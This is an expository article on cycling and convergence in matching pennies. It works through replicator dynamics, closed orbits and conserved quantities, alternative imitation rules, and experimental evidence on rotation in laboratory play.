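# Cycling and convergence in matching pennies: replicator dynamics, best-response learning and the experimental evidence

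## The game, its equilibrium and what cycling means

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to Heads or Tails, then show their coins at the same time. One player wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, and its textbooks use matching pennies as the simplest example of a contest in which a predictable player loses.

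In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose at random with even odds. When players start elsewhere and adjust as they go, some standard models predict that their behaviour circles the equilibrium forever, while others predict that it spirals towards or away from it. Experimenters have looked for these patterns in laboratory play.

| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
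| **Row plays Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row plays Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The row player wants a match, and their payoff comes first in each cell. The two payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so matching pennies is a zero-sum game.

Suppose both players are on Heads. The row player is winning, but the column player can turn a loss of 1 into a gain of 1 by switching to Tails. The coins then differ, so the row player gains by switching to Tails too. That makes a match again, so the column player goes back to Heads, and then the row player does too. After four switches the pair is back at (Heads, Heads). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. None of the four combinations here qualifies, because in each one player would gain 2 by switching.

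Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, draw a game as a diagram with one node for each cell and an arrow between any two cells that differ in one player's action, pointing to the cell that player prefers. An equilibrium in fixed actions is a node with no arrow leading out. Leaving ties aside, games with two players and two actions each have four types of diagram. Only the matching pennies type has no such node, because its arrows form a closed loop.

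### The mixed equilibrium

Let x be the probability that the row player chooses Heads and y the probability that the column player does. The row player's expected payoff is y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 from Heads and 1 − 2y from Tails. A player has no reason to mix unless both actions have the same expected payoff, so the row player mixes only if y = 1/2. The column player's expected payoff is 1 − 2x from Heads and 2x − 1 from Tails, so x = 1/2 by the same reasoning. The mixed equilibrium is therefore (1/2, 1/2).

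Each player's payoffs determine the other player's equilibrium mix. If the row player earns 5 instead of 1 when both coins show Heads, and the other payoffs stay the same, Heads brings the row player 5y − (1 − y) = 6y − 1 and Tails still brings 1 − 2y. The row player is then indifferent when the column player plays Heads with probability y = 1/4, down from 1/2. The column player's payoffs have not changed, so the row player still plays Heads with probability x = 1/2.

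People do not follow this logic closely. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) found that choice frequencies departed systematically from the mixed equilibrium across a range of experiments on games of this kind, and they could account for the departures with a model of noisy, risk-averse choice (*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*). So when payoffs are unequal, real play may cycle, if it cycles at all, around a point other than the calculated equilibrium.

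### The square of states

The pair (x, y) is the state of play. With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, the possible states fill a unit square whose corners are the four cells of the payoff table. It is often convenient to measure from the centre, using u = 2x − 1 and v = 2y − 1, which run from −1 to 1 and are both zero at the mixed equilibrium of the standard game. Heads then earns the row player 2v more than Tails does, and it earns the column player 2u less. The row player therefore has an incentive to move right when v is positive, and the column player has an incentive to move down when u is positive. Both incentives reverse when the signs do, so they point clockwise around the square, from top right to bottom right, bottom left, top left and back.

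The coordinates x and y can be read in two ways. In the first, they are the shares playing Heads in two large populations, one for each role. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, sets out the usual model, in which people occasionally get a chance to switch action and use a simple rule when they do. As the populations grow, chance matters less, and the solution of a differential equation closely approximates the path of the state over any fixed stretch of time.

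In the other reading there are two people, and x and y are either their probabilities of choosing Heads or their beliefs about each other. An observer cannot see these directly. A single pair's observed choices only jump from corner to corner of the square, whereas with eight people in each role, the share choosing Heads can be 3/8 or 5/8.

The readings also differ in how plausible it is that people simply choose whichever action currently pays better. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, imagine five thousand people in each role and several ways in which they might meet. One small group might play at each date while everyone else watches. Everyone might instead play at every date with a random partner, then learn only what share of the population chose each action. Or people might remember their own past encounters but know nothing about their current partner. In each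 case, it makes little sense to give up a payoff today to influence an opponent one will hardly ever meet again, whereas two people who play each other for hundreds of rounds do have a reason to try.

Under either reading the two roles need separate coordinates. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, treats such games as conflicts that take place only between two distinct populations. Suppose instead that a single population supplied both roles, with a share z of people who always play Heads. A Heads player would earn 2z − 1 in the row role and 1 − 2z in the column role, which averages to zero. A Tails player's earnings would also average to zero, so nobody would have a reason to change and the model would lose the conflict. Even if the share did change, it could only move up and down a line, not circle. Modellers can use a single population for some two-role games.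 van Strien (2024), in *Dynamics of Learning and Iterated Games*, sets as an exercise the proof that two populations that start out alike remain alike if the game is the same for both roles. Matching pennies does not meet this condition, because one role wins when the coins match and the other wins when they differ.

### Four things that "convergence" can mean

Suppose a state repeatedly circles the centre clockwise, visiting (0.8, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) in turn. Whether this counts as convergence to equilibrium depends on which of four claims is meant.

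The strongest claim is that the state itself approaches (1/2, 1/2) and stays near it. A common measure is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's mix. Against a given y the row player can earn at most |v|, and against a given x the column player can earn at most |u|. Their current payoffs, uv and −uv, cancel, so the gap in matching pennies is |u| + |v|. It is 2 at the corners and 0 at the centre. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) notes that in zero-sum games generally, the state approaches equilibrium exactly when the gap shrinks to zero. In the circuit above the gap is 0.6 at every step, so the state does not converge.

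A weaker claim is that the time average, the mean of the state over a long stretch of play, converges to equilibrium. The four states in the circuit average to exactly (0.5, 0.5). Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, illustrate the difference with the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, whose average tends to 1/2 although it does not look like a series of coin tosses. For two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium inside the square, *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that the time average reaches equilibrium under a family of learning rules, some of which never stop cycling in matching pennies. Averaging the states before computing the gap gives 0 for the circuit, while averaging the gaps gives 0.6.

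Beliefs converge exactly when time averages do if each player expects the opponent to repeat past frequencies, but this doesn't hold for every way of forming beliefs. Fudenberg and Kreps show this with an example in matching pennies. From the fourth round on, each player thinks the opponent is equally likely to use any action that has made up at least a tenth of the opponent's past play. Both players are therefore indifferent, and both break the tie by playing Heads in every third round and Tails in the rest. Their beliefs stay at the equilibrium, but the frequency of Heads tends to 1/3. Since the two always choose alike, the player who wants a match wins every round.

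Fudenberg and Kreps accept that a mixed equilibrium can be interpreted as an equilibrium in beliefs, in which each player need only believe that the other is unpredictable. But they object that players would have to overlook patterns as obvious as this one. They prefer to ask whether intended behaviour converges, meaning the probabilities with which players choose, which is again a question about the state.

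The remaining claim is that play comes close to equilibrium without settling there. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence ...*, distinguish two versions of it. One requires a small gap at a randomly chosen round up to round T, and the other only at the best round so far. They show that the two can differ greatly even when each player has only two actions. They study a learning rule that counts the latest payoff twice when it sets the next mix. Under this rule, the smallest gap up to round T is at most a constant times T^(−1/6) in every such game with a fully mixed equilibrium. No bound of that kind holds for the average gap, because for any horizon there is a game in which the rule spends long blocks of rounds far from equilibrium. Play eventually converges in each of these games, but there is no upper limit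 on the time it takes that holds for all of them.

Play can also be near equilibrium most of the time without settling there if players keep testing their beliefs about one another. Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, model players who hold a hypothesis about their opponents, test it against recent play and replace it when it fails. These players are near an equilibrium of the repeated game all but a small fraction of the time.

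### The shapes a path can take

A closed orbit is a path that returns exactly to its starting state and repeats. In the square, one can picture these orbits as nested rings around the centre. A small push moves the state onto another ring, where it keeps circling without returning to the old ring or drifting further out.

On an inward spiral, each lap is smaller than the last and the path approaches the equilibrium. If all nearby paths stay close to the equilibrium and converge to it, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. On an outward spiral, the laps grow until the path runs along the edges of the square, from one corner to the next. Almost everyone in a role then plays the same action until nearly all of them switch.

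A limit cycle is an isolated closed path that nearby paths approach. After a small push, the state returns to the same cycle, whereas in a family of neighbouring closed orbits it would move to a different one. Cason and colleagues describe a limit cycle in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, "Dumb", that is never the best reply to any single action. When players best-respond to past play, nearly every path ends up on a triangular cycle that leaves out Dumb, though the game's only equilibrium gives Dumb a probability of one half.

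The same arrows between cells can produce several of these shapes. In van Strien's treatment of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −b, and imitation of successful actions gives closed orbits when b = 1, inward spirals when b is smaller and outward spirals when b is larger. The adjustment rule matters as much as the payoffs. For zero-sum games played by two populations, Hofbauer notes that the standard imitation equations conserve a quantity along each path, that a variant by the biologist John Maynard Smith leads to equilibrium, and that other variants send almost every path to the boundary.

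### Equilibrium and dynamics as rival predictions

If both players toss fair coins in every round, each of the four cells comes up with probability 1/4, whatever happened in the round before. From any cell, the next round is equally likely to bring a clockwise step to the neighbouring corner, a counterclockwise step, a jump across the diagonal or no move. Over a long session, the clockwise and counterclockwise steps cancel on average. They also cancel when the cells are not equally likely, provided the rounds are independent and the probabilities fixed. If two cells have probabilities p and q, the chance of seeing one and then the other is pq in either order. A group's state still fluctuates around its average because the group is finite, but it has no preferred direction.

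Physicists say a system has detailed balance when every move is as frequent as its reverse. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) describes matching pennies as the simplest interaction that breaks detailed balance. In a model where players usually, but not always, pick the better action, adding even a small matching-pennies component to a different two-player game produces a steady circulation among the four cells.

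Average frequencies cannot distinguish cycling from convergence in matching pennies, because a population that circles the centre can have the same average as one that stays there. Cason and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two versions of their four-action game. The versions had identical equilibria, so equilibrium theory implied the same share of Dumb in both, but the equilibrium was stable under learning in only one. With high stakes, subjects in the unstable version played Dumb less often and were further from equilibrium than in the other treatments, although the share of Dumb stayed well above the zero that noiseless learning would imply.

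When cycling and equilibrium play produce the same average shares, only the order of play can distinguish them. *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?* reports a 2012 rock-paper-scissors experiment with twelve sessions of 300 rounds. The average shares were 0.357, 0.321 and 0.322, close to the equilibrium value of one third, yet the data rejected the hypothesis of zero net rotation (p = 0.016). In games closer to matching pennies, Wang and Xu (2012), in *Evolutionary Rotation in Switching Incentive Zero-Sum Games*, also found rotation, and its direction changed when the experimenters switched the payoff table.

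Clockwise rotation is therefore evidence against independent equilibrium play, but it does little to distinguish among the dynamic models, because nearly all of them imply it. The models differ in whether the cycles shrink, grow or stay the same size, and a laboratory session includes only a limited number of cycles. As Cason and colleagues point out, play that still shows a pattern when the session ends may be diverging, may be as close to equilibrium as it will get, or may still be converging.

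## Replicator dynamics in continuous time: closed orbits

Under the replicator dynamics, the cycles of matching pennies neither shrink nor grow. An action's share of its population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. According to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), Taylor and Jonker introduced the rule in 1978 and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983. Biologists first interpreted it as a model of natural selection, with payoffs representing reproductive success. Sandholm (2007) notes in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that the same equation describes people who imitate successful opponents.

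### From courtship to coins

The version for two populations grew out of a puzzle about courtship. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins imagined males who are either faithful or philandering, and females who are either fast or coy, meaning that they insist on a long courtship. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer (1986), in *The "Battle of the Sexes"*, give his numbers. A child is worth 15 to each parent, raising it costs 20 in total, and a long courtship costs each partner 3. Faithful males pay half the cost of raising the child, philanderers leave all of it to the female, and coy females end up with no child by a philanderer. The payoffs, with the male's first, are then:

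| | Fast female | Coy female |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful male** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Philandering male** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

When most females are fast, philandering males do better than faithful ones. As philandering spreads, coy females do better than fast ones, and as coyness spreads, faithful males do better than philanderers. Once most males are faithful, fast females do better again. The best responses cycle as in matching pennies, though the payoffs differ. The only equilibrium is mixed, with 5/8 of the males faithful and 5/6 of the females coy.

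A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants cannot spread in a population that uses it. This usual biological test of stability did not help here, because Selten had shown in 1980 that only pure strategies pass it in conflicts between two distinct roles. In 1981 Schuster and Sigmund wrote separate replicator equations for males and females, and found that the strategy shares in both groups oscillate around the equilibrium.

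Cressman and Krivan (2020) object that biological models of this kind treat all encounters as equally long, whereas a philanderer deserts at once to look for a new mate while the female is still caring for the offspring. This objection does not apply to matching pennies, where every round takes the same time.

### The equations for matching pennies

In matching pennies, Heads earns the row player v and Tails earns −v. The average payoff in the row population is xv − (1 − x)v = uv, so the share of Heads grows at the rate v − uv = v(1 − u). Since 1 − u = 2(1 − x), this gives

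x' = 2x(1 − x)v,

where the prime stands for the rate of change over time. In the column population Heads earns −u, Tails earns u, and the average is −uv. The growth rate of y is −u + uv = −u(1 − v), so

y' = −2y(1 − y)u.

The signs of v and −u give the game's clockwise incentives. The factor 2x(1 − x) is the chance that two people drawn at random from the row population have chosen differently, so that under imitation one has something to copy from the other. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone plays the same action, so an action that has disappeared never comes back. All four corners of the square are therefore rest points. A state on an edge moves clockwise along it, approaching the next corner but never reaching it.

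### A quantity that never changes

Inside the square, the product P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along every path. The rate of change of x(1 − x) is (1 − 2x)x' = −u · 2x(1 − x)v, so its proportional growth rate is −2uv. The rate of change of y(1 − y) is (1 − 2y)y' = −v · (−2y(1 − y)u), so its proportional growth rate is +2uv. The proportional growth rate of P is the sum of these two rates, which is zero.

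The row population's average payoff, uv, appears in both halves of this calculation. While the row players are winning, their population becomes more lopsided and the column population becomes more evenly mixed, at the same rate. When the column players are winning, the reverse happens.

So the state always stays on one contour line of P. Its path is a closed orbit if that contour is a loop and the state never gets stuck on it. In centred coordinates, 16P = (1 − u²)(1 − v²), which is 1 at the centre, 0 on the edges, and falls steadily along any straight line from the centre to the edge. Each such line therefore meets a given contour exactly once, so the contour is a single loop around the centre. The rates x' and y' are both zero only at the centre and the corners, and the loop passes through none of these points. The state's speed on the loop therefore stays above some positive minimum,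 and it completes a lap in finite time. It then repeats the lap forever, because the equations depend only on the current state.

The check for rest points is necessary. In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) construct a flow on the plane in which almost every path is a circle, but on some circles the state approaches a rest point and never passes it.

Suppose the state starts at (0.8, 0.5), where P = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04. Since v = 0 and u = 0.6, the rates are x' = 0 and y' = −0.3, so the state initially moves straight down. P stays constant, so when x = 1/2, 0.25 × y(1 − y) = 0.04. This gives y(1 − y) = 0.16, so y is either 0.2 or 0.8. The state moves clockwise, so it reaches (0.5, 0.2) first, then passes through (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) and returns to (0.8, 0.5).

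Between these four states the orbit bulges slightly towards the corners, passing through (0.724, 0.276) on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The duality gap rises from 0.6 at the four states to about 0.89 on the diagonals, so the players are never closer to equilibrium than they were at the start.

### How long a lap takes

Since u = 2x − 1 and x(1 − x) = (1 − u²)/4, the equations in centred coordinates are u' = (1 − u²)v and v' = −(1 − v²)u. Near the centre the squares are negligible, so the equations reduce to u' = v and v' = −u. This linear system has eigenvalues ±i. Because their real parts are zero, small deviations in the linear system neither die out nor grow, but rotate around the centre. Eigenvalues ±iω give a period of 2π/ω, so a small lap takes 2π, or about 6.28 units of time.

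Linearising at the equilibrium does not by itself prove that orbits close, because the neglected terms could turn them into spirals. Maynard Smith's payoff-adjusted replicator dynamics converge to the equilibrium, yet Hofbauer notes that they also have imaginary eigenvalues there.

The period of a larger orbit follows from the conserved quantity. Let R be the largest value that u reaches, so that u² + v² − u²v² = R² all the way round. Solving for v and substituting gives u' = √((R² − u²)(1 − u²)) on the stretch where u rises from 0 to R. The time this takes is a quarter of a lap, and it equals K(R), the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, which also gives the period of a pendulum with a wide swing. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer reduce the speed of rotation to the same integral. The full period is

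4K(R) = 2π(1 + R²/4 + 9R⁴/64 + …).

| Starting state | P | Crossing of the diagonal | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very near (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0625 | (0.5, 0.5) | 6.28 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.06 | (0.571, 0.429) | 6.35 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.04 | (0.724, 0.276) | 7.00 |
| (0.99, 0.5) | 0.0025 | (0.947, 0.053) | 12.1 |
| (0.999, 0.5) | 0.00025 | (0.984, 0.016) | 16.6 |

The period hardly changes over much of the square, then grows without limit as the orbit nears the edges. For wide orbits it is close to 2 ln(1/P), so a tenfold fall in P adds about 4.6 units of time. The orbit spends most of this extra time near the corners, where x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are both tiny and each population's mix of strategies changes slowly.

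### Unequal payoffs

The same calculations work for any game whose incentives run in a loop. Write a for what the row player gains by choosing Heads over Tails when the column player chooses Heads, and b for the gain from Tails over Heads when the column player chooses Tails. Write c for the column player's gain from Tails when the row player chooses Heads, and d for the gain from Heads when the row player chooses Tails. In this notation, Hofbauer's general equations for two actions per role become

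x' = x(1 − x)((a + b)y − b) and y' = y(1 − y)(d − (c + d)x).

The equilibrium is x* = d/(c + d) and y* = b/(a + b). Near it, x' changes with y at the rate x*(1 − x*)(a + b), and y' changes with x at the rate −y*(1 − y*)(c + d), while neither rate depends on its own coordinate. The squared eigenvalue is the product of these two rates:

λ² = −abcd / ((a + b)(c + d)).

In standard matching pennies all four gains are 2, which gives λ² = −1. If the row player earns 5 instead of 1 when both coins show Heads, a rises to 6, λ² becomes −1.5 and the period of a small orbit falls from 6.28 to 5.13. Dawkins's payoffs give gains of 10 and 2 for the males and 5 and 3 for the females, so λ² = −3.125 and the period is 3.55. Doubling every payoff halves the period, because the motion is twice as fast.

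The conserved quantity is now x^d (1 − x)^c y^b (1 − y)^a, and its contours are again loops around the equilibrium. If the two roles' interests agree and both players want to match, c and d are negative while a and b are positive, so λ² is positive and one eigenvalue is a positive real number. The mixed equilibrium is then a saddle, and almost every path leads to one of the two corners where the coins match.

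### The time average over an orbit

The time average of the state over a closed orbit equals the equilibrium. The proof uses the log odds of Heads in the row population, r = ln(x/(1 − x)), which changes at the rate x'/(x(1 − x)) = 2v, the payoff advantage of Heads over Tails. Since r returns to its starting value after one lap, 2v integrates to zero over the lap, so the average of v is zero and the average of y is 1/2. The log odds in the column population, s = ln(y/(1 − y)), change at the rate −2u, so the average of x is also 1/2.

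The average also converges if play stops in the middle of a lap. On the orbit through (0.8, 0.5), r always lies between −ln 4 and ln 4. After time T, the average of y therefore differs from 1/2 by at most 0.7/T. After 100 units of time, or about 14 laps, the error is less than 0.01, although the orbit has not shrunk.

With unequal payoffs, the same argument gives averages of d/(c + d) for x and b/(a + b) for y. In the standard game, the average payoffs and the frequencies of the four cells also match equilibrium. The quantity x(1 − x) returns to its starting value after a lap, and its growth rate is −2uv, so uv averages zero and neither side wins on average. Each cell therefore also comes up exactly a quarter of the time over a lap, since the frequency of (Heads, Heads), for example, is the average of (1 + u)(1 + v)/4.

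While play cycles, neither population falls far behind what it would have earned by always playing the same action. The growth rate of x is the payoff of Heads minus the average payoff. Integrating this over time shows that the row population falls behind always playing Heads by ln x(T) − ln x(0), which cannot exceed ln(1/x(0)). The same holds for Tails with 1 − x in place of x. From (0.8, 0.5), the total shortfall against either action is at most ln 5, or about 1.6, however long play lasts.

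### Volume and energy

Hofbauer explains the closed orbits by comparing the replicator dynamics with the conservative systems of mechanics. In log odds, the equations for matching pennies are r' = 2v and s' = −2u. A small patch of states expands or contracts at the rate ∂r'/∂r + ∂s'/∂s, and both terms are zero because v depends only on s and u depends only on r. The patch may stretch into a long thin spiral, because outer orbits take longer than inner ones, but its area stays the same.

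This rules out an asymptotically stable equilibrium inside the square. If all nearby paths converged to the equilibrium, a small disc of states around it would eventually fit into a disc a hundredth of its size, which is impossible if its area cannot change. The same argument rules out an attracting limit cycle or any other attracting set in the interior. It does not depend on payoffs adding to zero or on there being two actions per role. In any game between two populations, the payoff differences that drive one side's log odds depend only on the other side's mix, so the volume of a set of states stays constant.

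But volume preservation does not by itself keep paths in the interior. Log odds stretch the square into an infinite plane, which leaves room for paths to run off towards the edges, as they do when both players want to match. What keeps them in place in matching pennies is the second half of Hofbauer's account. He shows that games with two actions per role are Hamiltonian, which means that the motion follows the contours of an energy function, as it does for a pendulum without friction. In log odds, the energy function for matching pennies is

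E = 4 ln cosh(r/2) + 4 ln cosh(s/2).

The rate r' is the slope of E in the direction of s, and s' is minus the slope of E in the direction of r. In terms of x and y, E equals −2 ln(16P), so conserving the energy E is equivalent to conserving the product P. E is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit towards the edges, so a state with finite energy can never reach them.

The closed orbits are fragile. A small change in the rule can turn them into inward spirals, and updating in discrete steps can turn them into outward spirals. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer found a third possibility when they added genetics to the battle of the sexes. One gene affects only males and another only females. Each has two variants, whose fitness depends on how common the other gene's variants are. As selection weakens, the path approaches a limit cycle that coincides with one of the original closed orbits,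 the one with R² ≈ 0.46. In matching pennies, that orbit would cross y = 1/2 at about x = 0.84. The time average over the cycle still tends to the equilibrium as selection weakens.

### Larger zero-sum games

In larger zero-sum games between two populations, a similar quantity stays constant if some equilibrium uses every action. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium mix to the current mix, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, summed over the two populations. For matching pennies the sum is −½ ln(16P). A single constant quantity confines the state to a curve only if the state has two coordinates. With three actions per role the state has four coordinates, so the path can move over a three-dimensional surface.

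Such paths need not close, but almost all of them return arbitrarily close to their starting states infinitely often. Poincaré proved this for any flow that preserves volume and keeps every path within bounds. Both conditions hold in log odds, where paths stay within bounds because the constant divergence keeps them away from the edges. Boone and Piliouras credit the result for two-player games to earlier work and extend it to zero-sum games within one population, such as rock-paper-scissors. They prove that this recurrence occurs there if and only if some equilibrium uses every action. If none does, every path that starts in the interior converges to the boundary, and the actions that no equilibrium uses die out.

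Recurrence does not determine how the populations move between returns, and researchers have found chaotic motion in simulations of quite small zero-sum games. Recurrence also means that the populations are not improving anything, since *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) shows that no continuous function of the state can rise steadily along recurrent paths. On a closed orbit, for example, the function must return to its old value after one lap.

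Some games with more players still have closed orbits. Nagarajan, Mohamed and Piliouras (2018), in *Three Body Problems in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, study three players, each of whom uses one mix of two actions against both of the others. If all three pairs play zero-sum games and an interior equilibrium exists, every interior path is periodic. Their proof reduces the three coordinates to two. Suppose each pair plays standard matching pennies, with the lower-numbered player winning when the pennies match. The log odds then change at the rates r₁' = 2v₂ + 2v₃, r₂' = −2v₁ + 2v₃ and r₃' = −2v₁ − 2v₂, where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the centred shares of Heads. Since r₁' − r₂' + r₃' = 0, the path in log odds stays in a plane, and a recurrent path in a plane must close.

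Recurrence also holds in some games that are not zero-sum and under learning rules other than the replicator. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) proves it for all harmonic games, in which the gains and losses from changing one's action balance out, with suitable weights, in every cell. In matching pennies, for example, the loser in each cell would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. The proof covers all follow-the-regularised-leader rules, including the replicator dynamics. Under these rules, players add up the past payoffs of each action and favour the actions with the highest totals, subject to a penalty that smooths their choices.

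Hofbauer shows that without zero-sum or similar payoffs, a mixed equilibrium in typical games with three actions per role is unstable even when all its eigenvalues are imaginary. Paths can spiral towards it along one surface and away from it along another. Near the equilibrium, this drift is so slow that it shows only in long simulations.

### What attracts the paths

An attractor is a set of states that draws in all paths starting near it and contains no smaller set that does the same. Biggar and Shames (2024), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that every zero-sum game has exactly one attractor that draws in all interior paths, and that it depends only on which actions the players prefer in each situation, not on how strongly they prefer them. Following the arrows of the preference graph leads to a group of cells that the arrows never leave, and the attractor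 consists of all states that put weight only on those cells. In matching pennies the arrows pass through all four cells, so the attractor is the entire square. This is consistent with the closed orbits but does not predict where in the square the state will be.

*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) extends the negative part of this result to the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family. If every cell can be reached from every other by following the arrows, no set smaller than the full state space can be an attractor. Hofbauer's volume argument excludes attractors in the interior, and this result also excludes sets that touch the edges, such as the loop of four edges around the square.

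In larger games, a loop of cells can attract paths. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that whenever the arrows lead into a single loop and never out of it, that loop gives an attractor of the replicator dynamics. One example is Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies, in which the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Play approaches a loop through six of the eight cells. With two players and two actions each, the loop contains all four cells, and the set of states it spans includes the interior as well as the edges. In two-player games with an interior equilibrium, if play under the best-response dynamic settles into a loop of more than four cells, its time average does not converge to equilibrium.

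Outside zero-sum games, preferences alone do not determine the attractors of the replicator dynamics. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture that attractors and closed groups of cells always correspond one to one. In their counterexamples, the dynamics leave a closed group from some states by passing through mixtures, although no single change of action leads out of it. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game in which paths that start arbitrarily close to a closed group also drift away from it, and they give a sufficient condition on the payoffs themselves to prevent this.

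## Other imitation rules and finite populations

The closed orbits of the replicator dynamics depend on an exact cancellation between the two populations. Only some imitation rules preserve this cancellation, so the shape of the cycle depends on which rule individuals use.

### From copying to the replicator equations

Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considers people who meet a random opponent in each round and then see how one other person in the population fared. He compares the rules that raise expected payoffs whatever the matching scenario, and finds that one of them outperforms the rest. He later described this rule, proportional imitation, as one under which people never imitate someone who did worse, and imitate someone who did better with a probability proportional to how much better.

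In matching pennies each round pays +1 or −1, so under this rule a person copies only after losing, and only on seeing a winner. Let q be the probability of copying in that case. A row player on Tails loses when the opponent shows Heads, which has probability y, and a row player on Heads wins with the same probability. The chance that a person on Tails looks at a person on Heads is x(1 − x), so in each round a share qx(1 − x)y² of the row population moves from Tails to Heads. By the same reasoning, a share qx(1 − x)(1 − y)² moves the other way. Since y² − (1 − y)² = 2y − 1 = v, the net change in x is

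qx(1 − x)v.

The net change in y is −qy(1 − y)u. These are the replicator equations with speeds multiplied by q/2. Many individual switches are mistakes, because a winner may just have met the right opponent, but in a large population the mistakes average out. If q is small, the changes in each round are small and the path stays close to the continuous one for a while. Schlag therefore claims the approximation only for large populations in the short run.

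The same equations can arise even when people don't compare their payoffs with anyone else's. Benaïm and Weibull (2000), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, describe a rule in which a person who is dissatisfied with the current payoff copies a random member of the same population, whatever that member's payoff. If aspiration levels are spread evenly over a fixed range that contains all the payoffs, the chance of dissatisfaction falls linearly as the payoff rises. People then abandon higher-paying actions less often, which again gives the replicator dynamics.

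Both derivations need the switching probability to be linear in payoffs. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that the replicator equation no longer describes an infinite population if people use a non-linear rule such as the Fermi rule. Under that rule, a person adopts another's action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wΔ)), where Δ is the other person's payoff advantage and w sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice.

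Matching pennies still cycles under this change. If people compare the average payoffs of the two actions, the log odds of Heads in the two populations change at the rates r' = tanh(wv) and s' = −tanh(wu). G(r) + G(s) replaces the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) as the conserved quantity, where G(r) is the integral of tanh(w tanh(z/2)) from z = 0 to z = r. Its contours are loops around the centre, so the orbits are closed. The same argument works for any rule in which switching depends only on the payoff difference, increases with it, and is the same in both populations.

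### Dividing by the average payoff

Maynard Smith's payoff-adjusted replicator dynamics do break the cancellation. They divide each action's growth rate by the average payoff in its population. In matching pennies the averages are uv and −uv, which can be zero or negative, so the rule first adds a background payoff C to everyone's earnings. With C greater than 1, both denominators stay positive over the whole square, and the equations become

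x' = 2x(1 − x)v/(C + uv) and y' = −2y(1 − y)u/(C − uv).

Benaïm and Weibull's dissatisfaction rule leads to the same result if the range of aspiration levels scales with the population's average payoff. People then judge their payoffs relative to what others in their role earn.

Within a single population, dividing by the average payoff changes only how fast the state moves along its path. With two populations it changes the path itself, because the row players' average is high exactly when the column players' average is low, so the losing side has the smaller denominator and adjusts faster.

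The product P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is therefore no longer constant, because the losers' move towards an even mix now outpaces the winners' move away from one. The proportional growth rate of x(1 − x) is −2uv/(C + uv), and that of y(1 − y) is 2uv/(C − uv). Adding them gives

(ln P)' = 2uv[(C + uv) − (C − uv)]/(C² − u²v²) = 4u²v²/(C² − u²v²).

This is positive except on the two lines u = 0 and v = 0, which the path crosses without stopping. P therefore rises towards its maximum of 1/16, which it takes only at the centre. Every path that starts inside the square spirals into the equilibrium, which is asymptotically stable.

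The linearisation, u' = v/C and v' = −u/C, still describes a pure cycle, with eigenvalues ±i/C and a period of 2πC, because the inward pull comes from terms of third order in the distance from equilibrium. Hofbauer shows that, for a large class of rules under which better actions grow faster, the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium are a multiple of those of the replicator dynamics, apart from degenerate cases in which they vanish. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues of such rules therefore do not determine whether paths spiral inward or outward. For example, multiplying the growth rates by C + uv and C − uv instead of dividing by them leaves the eigenvalues imaginary but gives (ln P)' = −4u²v², and every path then spirals out to the edge. Mutation or anticipation of the opponent's moves would generally give the eigenvalues negative real parts and so stabilise the equilibrium at first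 order.

Because the pull is so weak near the centre, convergence is slow. Let D be the distance from the centre in the coordinates u and v. For small D, ln(16P) is about −D², and the average of u²v² over a circular lap is D⁴/8. The squared distance therefore shrinks at the rate

(D²)' ≈ −D⁴/(2C²).

Equivalently, 1/D² grows at the constant rate 1/(2C²), so after a long time t the distance D is about C√(2/t). Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007) find the same law for this payoff table in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*. Their distance, measured in x and y, is half of D and falls at a rate equal to its cube divided by C².

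Halving the distance from D to D/2 takes 6C²/D² units of time, so each halving takes four times as long as the one before. With C = 2 and a lap of about 12.6 units, going from D = 0.2 to D = 0.1 takes about 48 laps, and going on to 0.05 takes another 190. An observer who saw ten laps near the centre could not tell this path from a closed orbit. As C grows, the spiral becomes tighter and the paths approach those of the replicator dynamics.

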